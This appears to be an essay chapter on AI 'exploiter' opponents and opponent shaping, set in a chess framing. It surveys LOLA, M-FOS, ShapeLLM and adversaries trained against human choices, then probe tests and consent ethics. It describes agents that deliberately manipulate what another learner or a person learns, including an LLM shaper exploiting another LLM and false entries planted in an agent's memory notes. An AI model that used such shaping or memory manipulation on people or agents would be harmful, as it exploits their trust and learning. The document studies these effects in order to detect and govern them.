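In the main simulation, the person made ten decisions. The adviser was right 80% of the time and the person, when deciding alone, 90% of the time. The attacker could corrupt the advice but not the person's own judgment. If every corrupted answer that the person follows leads to an error, the formulas in *Position* give these expected totals:

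| Decisions attacked | Expected errors in ten decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| First | 1.9 |
| Last | 2.8 |
| First two | 1.9 |
| Last two | 2.7 |
| First and last | 3.4 |

The last row shows the result if trust returns after two decisions. Attacking the first decision helps the person slightly, because it puts them off an adviser who is less accurate than they are. The second of two consecutive attacks has no effect, because the person has already stopped following the advice. Spacing the attacks gives trust time to recover. In the simulations, the damage reached its maximum with two attacks.

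Fan and colleagues score an attack by all the errors that follow, including those the adviser would have caused anyway. Subtracting the neutral total of 2.0 errors, as in a reset-and-replay test, leaves 1.4 extra errors for the spaced attacks and −0.1 for an attack on only the first decision.

Fan and colleagues tested no human participants, and their results follow largely from the rule they assumed for how trust changes. They acknowledge that this rule is fixed and unrealistically simple. There is little other research to check it against. They surveyed 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

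The simulation also shows why a replay may have to begin well before the error. An exploiter that has offered three sound sacrifices may get the learner to decline an unsound fourth one that it should have accepted. If the designer replays only the fourth offer, with the same opponent and the earlier games in the learner's memory, the learner will still wrongly trust that the sacrifice is sound. The designer has to present the sacrifice as if it came from an opponent the learner has never played.

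### Composure as a skill

A chess player might object that staying calm and managing the clock are skills too. Players choose how to spend their time, so an exploiter that repeatedly gets someone into time trouble may have exposed poor time management. *Assessing Human Error* also found that extra time reduced the blunder rate proportionally more for stronger players, so they have more to gain from managing it well.

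Whether such errors are useful depends on what the training is for. Someone preparing for a tournament needs to practise handling difficult problems when time is short, because opponents will set them. But a player who wants to learn rook endings gains little from finding out that they play them badly with five seconds left.

The neutral state should be chosen to fit the same purpose. For the tournament player, a position in the fourth hour should be compared with how the learner plays after four hours against ordinary opponents, rather than when rested. Only tiredness beyond that would count as induced. If the tournament's rules forbid distracting an opponent, the neutral state should not include being insulted.

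Composure can be measured by putting other players under the same pressure. In this invented example, everyone plays the same position:

| | Two minutes left | Five seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Other players with the same rating | 10% errors | 25% errors |
| Learner | 10% errors | 50% errors |

Under time pressure, the learner's error rate rises by 40 points. The rate would rise by 15 points for most players of its strength, and the additional 25 suggests that the learner handles time pressure unusually badly. It plays the position as well as its peers when it has two minutes, so a coach would have it practice on the clock.

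The same game can therefore contain both a manufactured mistake and an exposed weakness. If a player misses a knight fork only because the exploiter ran down their clock, that mistake is manufactured. But if the player also spends ten minutes on a routine opening move against other opponents, poor time management is a weakness they already had. Similarly, the language model that left its king in the centre may have no problem with castling, but if it accepts false rule changes from anyone, the exploiter has exposed its gullibility.

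## Did the opponent change what the learner learns?

If an exploiter has taught a learner to grab a pawn with an early queen raid, the learner will still try the raid next week against someone else, because rest removes tiredness but not habits. A replay can therefore make the habit look like a weakness the learner already had.

To detect whether the exploiter changed what the learner learns, a designer has to know how the learner played before it faced the exploiter. It also helps to know how one player can influence what another learns, because an exploiter can discover this strategy, called opponent shaping, even if nobody designed it to.

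### Looking one learning step ahead

Most learning programs treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine how the exploiter and the learner play, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected results. An ordinary learning step changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest while θ₂ stays where it is:

change in θ₁ = δ × ∇₁V₁

Here δ is the size of the step, and ∇₁ (the gradient) is the rate of change with respect to θ₁.

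Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method called LOLA that takes the other player's learning into account. LOLA assumes that the learner is about to make an ordinary step of its own, η × ∇₂V₂, and evaluates the exploiter's payoff after that step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η × ∇₂V₂)

For small steps, the rule for changing θ₁ then gains one extra term:

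change in θ₁ = δ × ∇₁V₁ + δ × η × (∇₂V₁)ᵀ × ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the exploiter would gain if the learner played differently. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the exploiter's play changes the direction of the learner's updates. Their product pushes the exploiter towards play that trains the learner to behave in ways that benefit the exploiter.

Suppose the learner tries the queen raid in a share y of its games, and the exploiter lets a share x of the raids succeed and punishes the rest. The learner gains one point from a successful raid and loses one from a punished raid, and the exploiter's score is the opposite, so the exploiter's expected score is V₁ = y × (1 − 2x). The ordinary gradient is −2y, which is negative whenever the learner raids at all, so an ordinary step makes the exploiter punish more raids. The extra term works in the opposite direction, because successful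 raids train the learner to raid more. With x = 0.1 and η = 0.5, it equals 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8.

| Share of games with a raid | Ordinary gradient | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 60% | −1.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 |

The LOLA exploiter lets more raids succeed while they are rare, then punishes more of them once they are common. How long it makes this sacrifice depends on the learner's learning rate, η. With η = 0.1, it would let extra raids succeed only while the learner raids in fewer than 8% of its games.

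Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Two ordinary learners playing each other averaged −1.99, which means they defected almost all the time. When LOLA played an ordinary learner, LOLA averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. The ordinary learner therefore did better when LOLA shaped its learning than when it played another ordinary learner, although LOLA considered only its own payoff.

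LOLA requires the other player's θ, or an estimate of it from their moves, and predicts only one learning step ahead. It also assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner, which *COLA* (2022) points out makes its predictions inconsistent against any other kind. A person's learning rule is unknown, so an exploiter with human opponents needs another method.

### Shaping over many games

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats a series of games as one long game. Its method, M-FOS, chooses how to play each game, and the learner updates between games. M-FOS is rewarded for its total score over the series, which included 100 of the learner's updates in the prisoner's dilemma experiments. M-FOS learns by trial and error which early sacrifices lead to higher scores later, so it needs no formula for how the learner learns.

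M-FOS averaged −0.51 against an ordinary learner, and the learner averaged −2.14. The learner would have done better by defecting every time, since a player who does that can't average less than −2. M-FOS first copied the learner's previous move in each round, which taught the learner to cooperate. It then alternated between defecting and a strategy that took most of the gains from cooperation, and the learner never adapted in time.

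Those figures come from the better of two ways of training M-FOS. With the other, M-FOS averaged about −0.75 and the learner −1.69, better than the −1.98 that two ordinary learners averaged. Both methods used the same reward, but the first produced a shaper that harmed the learner, while the second produced one that helped it. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits ordinary learners, while two M-FOS agents trained together learn to reciprocate.

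Matching pennies is closer to chess because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player picks heads or tails. One wins if the picks match, and the other wins if they differ. Picking at random guarantees an average of zero, but M-FOS averaged +0.20 against the ordinary learner by repeatedly drawing it towards predictable choices.

M-FOS uses one network to choose a strategy for the next game and another to play it. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) replaces both with a single network called Shaper, which keeps its memory until the end of a series of games and then clears it. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change during the series, so anything it finds out about a particular learner must be stored in that memory. Khan and colleagues explain that this helps in rock-paper-scissors because a learner would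 soon find the best reply to any fixed strategy except random play, while a shaper with a memory can respond to what the learner has just learned.

An exploiter that plays thirty games against a learner that updates between them, and earns a point for each of the learner's errors, has the same incentive as M-FOS and Shaper to influence what the learner learns, even if its designer adds no shaping term to the reward. This incentive mostly disappears if the reward covers only the current game and the designer restores the learner to its earlier state before the next one, because giving up points in one game then brings no benefit in later games.

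### Shaping a language model

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted these methods to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and gave each move as a single letter. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

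Training ran in series of five games, each 20 rounds long. The learner's prompt contained the rules and the previous round's moves, and the learner updated its weights after every game. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of each combination of moves across the series. The shaper updated its weights only after the fifth game, to raise its total score. After training, each pair played 100 games.

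| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary learner with move counts, against an ordinary learner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper, against an ordinary learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |

These are average points per round over five training runs. The learner kept cooperating in nearly every round while the shaper defected, although always defecting would have guaranteed the learner at least 1 point per round. The shaper cooperated often at first, then much less, then held steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. Learners that started out less cooperative had to be encouraged for longer but ended up almost as badly off.

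The middle row of the table is a control for the extra information in the shaper's prompt. It shows that counting moves is not enough to exploit the other player. But the counts restarted with every game, so the control doesn't separate the effect of remembering earlier games from that of being trained on the total score.

The result is a clear case of a manufactured mistake, since ordinary learners trained without a shaper learned to defect. It may also be close to a best case for the shaper. Garcia Segura and colleagues tuned the shaper's training settings separately for different games and opponents, and they tested only one small model. In the main evaluation, each trained pair played only each other, so it is unclear whether the learner would also cooperate with a stranger who defects. A coach would care most about that question, because a habit that appears only against the exploiter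 does little harm elsewhere.

### Experiments on people

This kind of training takes millions of games, too many to play against a person. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead fitted a recurrent neural network (a network with an internal memory) to records of how people had performed each of three tasks. For each task, they then trained an adversary against this model and tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

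In the first task, a bandit task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and a smiling or sad face showed whether the choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, and its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. The researchers fitted the model to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others.

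People chose the target 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary started by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the model was choosing the target regularly, the adversary put rewards on the other square, where the model was unlikely to find them. If the model tried the other square and got nothing, the adversary often waited until the model returned to the target before placing another reward on the other square. Both squares had the same number of rewards, but people saw far more of the target's.

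The 70% figure measures influence over people's choices, and their losses could be much smaller. Someone who preferred the target because it had rewarded them more often was responding sensibly to the evidence, but the adversary had selected that evidence and so manufactured the preference. A chess exploiter could do something similar by playing well when the learner tries a particular sound opening and badly in all other games.

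The second task, go/no-go, measured errors directly. In each of 350 trials, people saw a symbol and had to press the space bar if it was a common "go" symbol and do nothing if it was a rare "no-go" symbol. The adversary could change the order of the symbols but not the number of each, and it received no information about people's responses. People made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's order, about 23% more than the 9.5 they made with a random order.

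This adversary probably did not teach people much. People tended to make more no-go errors late in the task even when the order was random, and the adversary moved more of the no-go symbols towards the end. It could not put them all there, because people would then have expected them and paid more attention. The adversary mostly placed the hard trials where people already did badly, so the extra errors look more like the result of that placement than of changed learning.

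The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any amount to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

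The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously in the early rounds, especially after very small investments, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The fair adversary also built trust with early repayments, but it used the larger investments that followed to even out the two players' total earnings, and it left a smaller gap between them than either the profit-seeking adversary or the random trustee did. Because the two adversaries began in similar ways, a designer could not have told from the opening rounds alone which one would later exploit the investor.

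### An adversary that works on one kind of learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a bandit adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how well each option pays. They then swapped the two adversaries' targets. This table shows how often the target square was chosen:

| | Tested on a model of Q-learning | Tested on a model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained against Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
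| Adversary trained against people's choices | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Choosing the two squares equally often would give 50%, so both adversaries lost most of their influence over the unfamiliar target. All four figures come from simulations. The supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues shows that even the swapped adversaries played only against fitted models, not people.

The adversaries depended on how their targets learn. An exploiter that shows no harmful shaping when tested on an artificial stand-in may therefore still shape a human, who learns differently. The weak results after the swap also show that an attack can fail to transfer even when the adversary caused the errors, so poor transfer is not evidence that an error is an exposed weakness.

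### Probe positions before and after the match

The most direct way to detect a taught habit is to test the learner before and after the match on *probe positions*, a fixed set of positions that the exploiter plays no part in. Some should give the learner a chance to repeat what the exploiter may have taught, such as the queen raid, and others should be unrelated to it. For both tests, the learner should be rested and have its usual amount of time, so that an induced state isn't mistaken for a new habit.

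A simple comparison of the two tests isn't enough, because learners also change for other reasons. They improve with practice, forget things and take lessons. The designer therefore needs a control group that plays the same number of games against ordinary opponents. These are invented error rates on the probes:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played the exploiter | 20% | 32% | +12 points |
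| Played ordinary opponents | 20% | 16% | −4 points |

The exploiter's effect on learning is the difference between the two changes:

learning effect = 12 − (−4) = 16 percentage points

Without the control group, the designer would have missed the 4 points of improvement that the exploiter prevented. With 25 people in each group and 20 probes per test, the standard error is about 4 points, or somewhat more if people differ in how much they learn.

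An individual player has no control group, but the designer can compare probes where the queen raid is possible with probes where it isn't. If the player's error rate rises from 20% to 40% on the first kind and falls from 20% to 18% on the second, general tiredness or lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The player may still have learned the raid from a book in the same month, so it helps to check whether the exploiter had been letting it succeed.

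The probes can also teach mistakes. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, gave students a multiple-choice test and later asked them general-knowledge questions without options, warning them not to guess. The earlier test helped students recall correct answers, but they also gave some of its wrong options as facts, more often when each question had included more wrong options. A chess probe should therefore show a board and ask for a move instead of listing several tempting ones. An exploiter that keeps presenting the same plausible bad move might have a similar effect, even if the move never succeeds.

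If the learner is artificial, its designer can save a frozen copy before the match, then train one copy against the exploiter and another against ordinary opponents. All three versions can play each probe thousands of times. Comparing the two trained copies shows the exploiter's effect, and comparing each with the frozen copy shows whether it improved or got worse.

The designer can also repeat the whole match with learning switched off by restoring the learner to its original state before every game. Suppose the normal learner loses its queen in a raid in 18 of 30 games, and the restored one does so in only 2. The other 16 errors depended on what the learner learned during the match. The restored learner may still have more weaknesses than those 2 losses reveal, because the exploiter may have spent the second match trying to exploit a habit that never formed, when a different exploiter would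 have looked for existing weaknesses.

The exploiter's own results may give an early warning. The queen-raid exploiter and the profit-seeking trustee both accept losses at first and make up for them later. An exploiter that is simply getting better at the game will also improve its results over time, so the designer should look for early moves that worsened its own results and made sense only if they changed the learner's later play.

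Probes can only detect habits that someone thought to test for. If an exploiter taught a learner to defend too passively in one rare kind of middlegame, a set of probes about openings would show no change. Drawing some probes from the exploiter's own games reduces this risk, especially if they include positions similar to those where the exploiter gave something up. But the designer has to pick these probes after the match, so the "before" measurement can only come from a frozen copy of the learner or from its earlier games.

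### Learning without changing the weights

Freezing a learner's weights prevents shaping only if the learner carries nothing else from one game to the next. The simulated runner that fell over at the sight of a contorted blocker had no memory, so its opponent could not have taught it anything. In the bandit task, Dezfouli and colleagues froze the weights of a model of human choice before training the adversary, but the adversary still led the model to choose the target option 76.4% of the time. The adversary did this through the model's internal state, which changed after every choice.

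Language model agents can learn in the same way from a long conversation or from files of notes. Suppose a chess-playing agent writes a short summary after each game and reads all its summaries before the next. The exploiter lets ten queen raids succeed, and the agent writes that the raid reliably wins a pawn. The agent will then raid against other opponents, even though its weights haven't changed.

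To find out where the habit is stored, the designer can combine old and new weights with old and new notes. These are invented error rates on the queen-raid probes for an agent that also updates its weights:

| | Notes from before the match | Notes from after the match |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from before the match | 10% | 45% |
| Weights from after the match | 15% | 50% |

The new notes add 35 points and the new weights add 5. Deleting the notes would remove most of the damage, but also anything useful the agent had written down. A frozen copy therefore has to include the learner's memory as well as its weights, for the same reason a designer resets the memory before a replay.

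A false entry in an agent's memory can be an induced state or a changed habit, depending on how long it lasts. An entry that disappears when the game ends resembles time pressure or anger, but one that the agent carries into games against other opponents works like something the agent has learned.

### Teachers shape their pupils too

Opponent shaping is not always harmful, since every good teacher also changes what a pupil learns. A chess coach may let a pupil's attack succeed to build confidence, or punish the same careless move until the pupil stops playing it.

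Garcia Segura and colleagues give an example of shaping that helps both players. In the stag hunt, each player chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. Two stag hunters get 4 points each, and two hare hunters get 1 each. If the players choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points because both ended up hunting hares in nine out of ten training runs. With a shaper, both players hunted stags in every run and averaged 3.96.

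The shaper's own score was also 3.96 in the prisoner's dilemma, where the learner got 0.10. A high score for the shaper therefore doesn't show whether its shaping was good for the learner. Khan and colleagues found a similar contrast with Shaper. In a prisoner's dilemma played by moving around a grid, Shaper scored 22.44 and its partner 21.49, while players in the baselines without shaping scored roughly 6. In a coin-collecting game, Shaper scored 4.63 and its partner −3.35, compared with about zero for the partner in those baselines.

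Researchers have also studied helpful shaping in larger groups. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) simulated companies and investors facing climate risk. Agents trained with a shaping method produced more total wealth than those trained with the other methods tested. The researchers had first made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, to create a real conflict between private and common interests.

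In all these cases, the shaper did well partly by making the other player better off. This can't happen within a single game of chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and an exploiter rewarded for the learner's errors gains directly from the learner's bad habits. Any benefit to the learner from the exploiter's shaping has to appear in the learner's games against other people.

Rewarding the exploiter for the learner's score when the two play each other would not solve the problem, because the exploiter could let the learner win. Garcia Segura and colleagues tried something similar by rewarding a shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper cooperated while the learner defected, so the learner scored well without having learned to cooperate.

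A designer can use the probe test to distinguish teaching from harmful shaping by looking at all the positions together. Suppose a coach persuades a pupil to give up the queen raid and develop the other pieces first. The pupil makes fewer errors on the raid probes, but at first makes new ones in the unfamiliar positions that follow. Those new errors are strictly manufactured mistakes, because the pupil would not have made them without the coach, but they are acceptable if the pupil's overall results improve.

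The timing of the second test also matters. In this example, the pupil might make errors in 20% of all probe positions before the lessons, 24% a week after them and 12% three months later. A single test after a week would make the coach look harmful. An exploiter's lesson could show the opposite pattern, with good results until other opponents learn to punish the raid. The designer should therefore test again after the learner has played other people for a while. A pupil who agreed to learn a new opening will usually accept a few bad weeks, but someone who only asked for practice games may not.

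## What the learner agreed to

A learner's consent affects whether an opponent was entitled to cause an error, but not whether the opponent caused it. If a pupil loses some games because a coach taught them a new opening, the errors have the same cause whether or not the pupil asked to learn it. But only a pupil who asked had agreed to risk those errors.

A chess player preparing for a noisy tournament hall asks a sparring program to send her distracting messages during practice games, at moments she can't predict. In matched positions, she blunders 10% of the time without a message and 30% of the time with one. The extra blunders are manufactured mistakes, and would be even if she hadn't agreed to the messages. But she has no complaint, because the program did what she asked.

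Suppose a chess site secretly replaces some members' human opponents with an exploiter. The exploiter steers one member into rook endings without rushing or annoying him, and he misplays them just as he does against everyone else, so his errors are exposed weaknesses. He still has good reason to complain, because he thought he was playing another member, lost rating points and never agreed to be studied.

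| | The learner agreed | The learner did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed weakness | A coach steers a pupil into rook endings, as arranged | A site secretly matches a member with an exploiter |
| Manufactured mistake | A program sends the distracting messages a player asked for | An opponent sends such messages uninvited |

A player's consent does not itself affect what causes her mistakes. She may find messages less distracting if she expects them, but a warning would have the same effect without her agreement. Some noise is also part of her normal play because she is preparing for noisy halls, and that would be true even if this opponent had no permission to make noise.

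### What makes consent valid

The learner has to know what the opponent may do and what the downsides could be, including any that outlast the game. They also have to understand what they have read. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain*, a review of trials in which some patients receive a dummy device, warns that participants may not grasp all the implications of the dummy treatment and recommends that researchers evaluate their understanding. Similarly, a chess player could read that an opponent may "encourage certain openings" without realising that this means spending thirty games being trained in a bad habit.

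Consent also has a scope. A player who agrees to extra time pressure in ten practice games has not agreed to it in rated games, or given the coach permission to show a file of their weaknesses to their next opponent.

Finally, the learner must be free to refuse and to withdraw. A pupil whose coach also picks the school team may not feel able to say no. A player who loses rating points for leaving a game is not entirely free to stop.

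The designer can't replace the learner's answer with a guess about what most people would accept. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, argues that a participant who objects to a trivial deception has a legitimate grievance even if nearly everyone else would have agreed to it. Um contrasts this with a participant who would have stayed away if she had known that the laboratory walls were pink. A researcher who never imagined that the colour mattered has made an honest oversight. A designer who knows about a tactic and leaves it out of the description, assuming that reasonable players wouldn't mind, can't claim the omission was an oversight.

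Deception can be justified without consent. Um accepts, for example, that saving a life might justify it. Finding out that someone plays rook endings badly does not seem that urgent.

### What a game already licenses

Chess players rarely sign an agreement before they play, but each expects the other to set traps. *I shall feint* (Holt, 2026) explains Kathleen Pearson's 1973 distinction between two kinds of deception in sport. *Strategic deception* is part of the game, as when a hockey player fakes a move to the left. *Definitional deception* breaks the agreement to play that game, and cheating is the clearest example. In chess, a quiet move that hides a threat is strategic deception, while secretly consulting an engine is definitional. Similarly, Um points out that poker players agree to let others bluff about their hands, but not to let anyone keep an extra card up a sleeve.

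Holt suggests that cheats may be playing a different game from the one they agreed to, with either fewer rules or a different goal. An exploiter that is rewarded for the learner's errors has a different goal even if all its moves are legal. The comparison is imperfect because Holt has secret rule-breaking in mind, but a learner who believes that both sides are trying to win will misread a pawn that the exploiter gives away to build up a bad habit. The designer should therefore tell the learner what the exploiter is rewarded for.

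Pearson's distinction leaves open whether strategic deception is acceptable because it draws on the skills of the sport or because the players have agreed to it. Weimer (2016), in *Autonomous Authorization of Deception in Sport*, argues that the agreement ultimately makes it acceptable, and that later accounts based on skill also depend on agreement. These include the account by Pfleegor and Rosenberg, who think two categories are too few and propose a more detailed classification. If Weimer is right, two friends playing chess can agree to allow deception that isn't a chess skill, such as bluffing in the chat, and to exclude deception that is, such as setting opening traps.

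It is often unclear what players have agreed to, especially when the rules don't cover a tactic. The philosopher Leslie Howe defines *gamesmanship* as seeking an advantage by manipulating the rules without breaking them, or by unsettling the opponent. According to Holt, Howe rejects strong forms, such as grossly intimidating trash talk, but accepts weak forms, such as a fast break, as permissible and often necessary for skilful play. Holt adds a moderate category for uncertain cases, such as edging into an opponent's personal space.

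A dispute in professional darts shows how uncertain these cases can be. In the final of the 2018 Grand Slam, Gerwyn Price celebrated his throws loudly and aggressively, often close to his opponent, Gary Anderson. Anderson grew angry and lost eight of the last ten legs. According to Cartlidge's *Gamesmanship in Professional Darts*, no rule forbade the celebrations, but the sport's regulator fined Price £11,500 for gamesmanship in that match and an earlier one. Anderson might have lost those legs anyway, so they don't prove that the celebrations caused his errors. The fine concerned whether Price was entitled to behave as he did.

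Leota and Turp would treat such tactics as strategic excellence until someone bans them. Their example is the hockey player Sean Avery, who waved his stick in the opposing goalkeeper's face. This was legal, but the league banned it the next day. Cartlidge replies that tactics the rules don't mention aren't all alike. The rules of darts don't mention "grouping", or landing darts close together, but nobody would mistake it for gamesmanship.

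Even if Leota and Turp are right about human athletes, their approach works badly for an exploiter. A person who grew up playing a sport knows many of its unwritten rules and has a reputation to lose, but a program trained to cause errors will use any effective tactic its designer hasn't forbidden. Some learner then has to suffer each new tactic before the designer can ban it. A list of permitted tactics avoids this because it excludes anything the designer didn't think of.

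*Article 11* of the Laws of Chess, published by the international chess federation FIDE, forbids players to distract or annoy an opponent "in any manner whatsoever", and gives unreasonable draw offers and noise as examples. A tournament player has therefore not agreed to insults, even though the evidence that insults make people play worse is weak. The player has accepted difficult positions, unsound sacrifices and quick replies. It is much less clear that someone who enters a single game has agreed to let an opponent spend thirty games trying to change how they play.

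### Agreeing to be deceived

Researchers who study people have a similar problem, because some experiments work only if the participants hold a false belief. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) describes a design with four groups. Half the participants receive a drug and half a dummy pill, and within each half the researchers tell some people the truth about which they received and others the opposite. Comparing the groups separates the effect of the drug from the effect of expecting it, but the researchers have to lie to two of the groups.

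Miller and colleagues propose *authorised deception*. Before people decide whether to take part, the researchers say that they have "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", that an ethics committee has confirmed that the major risks are described accurately, and that an explanation will follow. People then decide whether to accept the deception without knowing what it is.

The warning could make people suspicious and change the results. Miller and colleagues cite two experiments that found no such effect. Holmes and Bennett told psychology students to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks, which never came. Students who had heard that psychologists occasionally use deception reported as much anxiety as the others, and their pulse and breathing were similar. But they had been warned only about psychology in general, not about that experiment. Wiener and Erker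 gave 68 students the transcript of a rape trial and told some of them the wrong verdict. Half of the students had first read that "you may be purposefully misinformed", and this made no difference to how they assigned responsibility.

Neither result is strong evidence that a warning is harmless. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that psychology students may expect deception even without a warning. With 34 people in each group, an experiment like Wiener and Erker's would probably miss a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. A chess player who knows that a trick is coming can look for it. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* argues that forewarned participants would try to guess what the researchers had misdescribed, with unpredictable effects on the results, and that the warning might make some of them anxious.

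Um thinks the general warning is also too vague for sufficiently informed consent, and suggests two ways to make it more specific. In *disjunctive informing*, researchers list the possibilities without revealing which will occur, for example that a pill is either an active drug or sugar. In *domain specification*, they say what they may deceive participants about and promise honesty about everything else. A chess designer could combine the two by telling learners, "In about half of these games, your opponent will try to mislead you in the chat. It will never mislead you about the rules, your clock or how we use your games."

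Disjunctive informing also provides a control group. Suppose a player who has accepted this offer erred in 12% of positions before hearing about the chat tricks, and now errs in 25% in games with tricks and 9% in games without them. The warning seems to have made her more careful. Comparing the trick games with her old games gives an effect of 13 percentage points, while comparing them with the new games without tricks gives 16. The second comparison is fairer because she was equally on her guard in both sets of games. It still can't show how she would respond to a trick without any warning, which may be what the designer most wants to know.

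### Phishing tests at work

Employers face this dilemma when they run phishing simulations. Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender to get people to reveal a password or open a harmful file. In a simulation, the company's security team sends staff harmless versions and records who falls for them. Announcing the date would defeat the purpose, so a company may tell employees only that it runs such tests from time to time. The long gap between the warning and the test gives people's extra caution time to fade.

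The general notice resembles domain specification, but employees usually can't opt out and may fear for their jobs if they object, so the company is relying mainly on its authority to protect its own systems. That authority has limits. Suppose the security team sends a test message promising a bonus to staff whose pay the company has just frozen. Criminals can make the same promise, so the test may well expose a real weakness, but it also abuses the employees' trust in their employer.

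If the message also quoted confidential payroll details, the test would be poor as well as cruel. An employee who would ignore anything an outsider could write might believe it, so the employer would have manufactured the mistake by using inside information. A company can reduce both problems by ruling out certain subjects and inside information in advance, letting staff help draw up the list, and promising not to punish people who fail.

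### When the learner comes to approve

Many researchers try to make up for deception with a *debrief*, in which they explain afterwards what they did and why. Um and Miller and colleagues agree that this can reduce the harm but can't supply the missing consent. By then, the participant can forgive the researcher or be angry, but can no longer decline to take part.

Approval given afterwards is even less reliable if the opponent has changed what the learner wants. A chess pupil who has won ten games with an early queen raid may enjoy the style and be glad of the lessons. But the opponent produced that enthusiasm by letting the raids succeed, so the pupil's thanks are poor evidence that the opponent's influence was acceptable.

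But good teaching also changes preferences. Many players find endings dull until someone teaches them to play endings well, and it would be odd to dismiss their later enjoyment because they didn't foresee it. They knew less about endings when they formed their earlier opinion. Neither the earlier nor the later judgment is always better.

Approval carries more weight if the learner still gives it after a full explanation. In this case, the pupil would still want to play the raid after learning that the exploiter lost those ten games on purpose and that stronger opponents punish it. The learner can also set the standard for success in advance, such as better results in slow tournament games six months later, so that a change in taste can't alter it.

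New permissions during the match need more care. A learner should be able to narrow the list of permitted tactics at any time, with immediate effect. Before the learner widens it, the designer could require a week away from the exploiter. The break would not undo any shaping, but it would make it harder for the exploiter to get new permissions while the learner is excited or angry.

### Does an artificial learner have to agree?

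On one view, consent doesn't apply to artificial learners. A Go program such as KataGo cannot understand a list of tactics, and there is little reason to think it minds losing. Permission then has to come from whoever owns or operates the program, because an attack can use up computing time, spoil a program that is still learning or reveal a flaw that others could exploit. KataGo is publicly available, and Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against frozen copies, so most of these concerns hardly arose. But if an agent handles customers' money, its owner can't consent on their behalf to losses caused by a test.

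A second view would give some weight to the learner's own answer if the learner is a language model that can read and discuss the list. But the answer depends on the model's training and the wording of the question. A developer who wanted agreement could train the model to agree, which repeats the problem of the pupil who has come to like the queen raid. A refusal from a model trained to agree would be more informative than its agreement.

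Others might compare artificial learners with children or animals, whose guardians decide for them but are supposed to act in their interests. If a learner had experiences that could go badly for it, the owner's permission would not be enough, because the owner might gain from a test that harmed the learner. No one has settled whether any current system has such experiences. Training the opponent against a copy of the learner would protect the original from lasting changes, but not the copy.

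Sometimes the artificial learner stands in for a person. A designer can fit a Maia model to someone's published chess games and train an exploiter against it without contacting them. The model has nothing to agree to, but the exploiter learns to beat that person, who should have a say before anyone uses the exploiter against them.

### A record of permissions

To make consent measurable, the designer can record it as a list of tactics before the match. One player's list might look like this:

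| Tactic | Allowed? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards positions the learner plays badly | Yes | None |
| Reply quickly to create time pressure | Yes | Practice games only |
| Send distracting messages | Yes | Five per game, no insults |
| Lose on purpose to encourage a habit | No | |
| Mislead the learner about the rules | No | |
| Anything else outside ordinary play | No | |

Software can enforce some of these limits, for instance by blocking a sixth message. It can't block losing on purpose, because each move is legal. The designer can instead use an engine to flag moves that throw away much of the exploiter's winning chances, then check whether they cluster in one opening. Ten flagged moves in the same opening are suspicious, even though any one of them could be an honest blunder.

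The designer should count breaches separately from errors, because a forbidden insult is a breach even if it doesn't change the learner's play, while a permitted message can lead the learner to lose a queen without being a breach. To find out how much damage the breaches did, the designer can replay positions with only the forbidden tactics removed.

A *comprehension check* tests whether the learner understood the list. The designer could describe eight tactics and ask whether the opponent may use each one, including both permitted and forbidden tactics so that a learner who always answers yes fails. Someone guessing would get all eight right about once in 256 attempts, or at least seven right about once in 28. The check should also cover lasting effects, because a learner can know exactly what the opponent may do and still not realise that a habit might persist.

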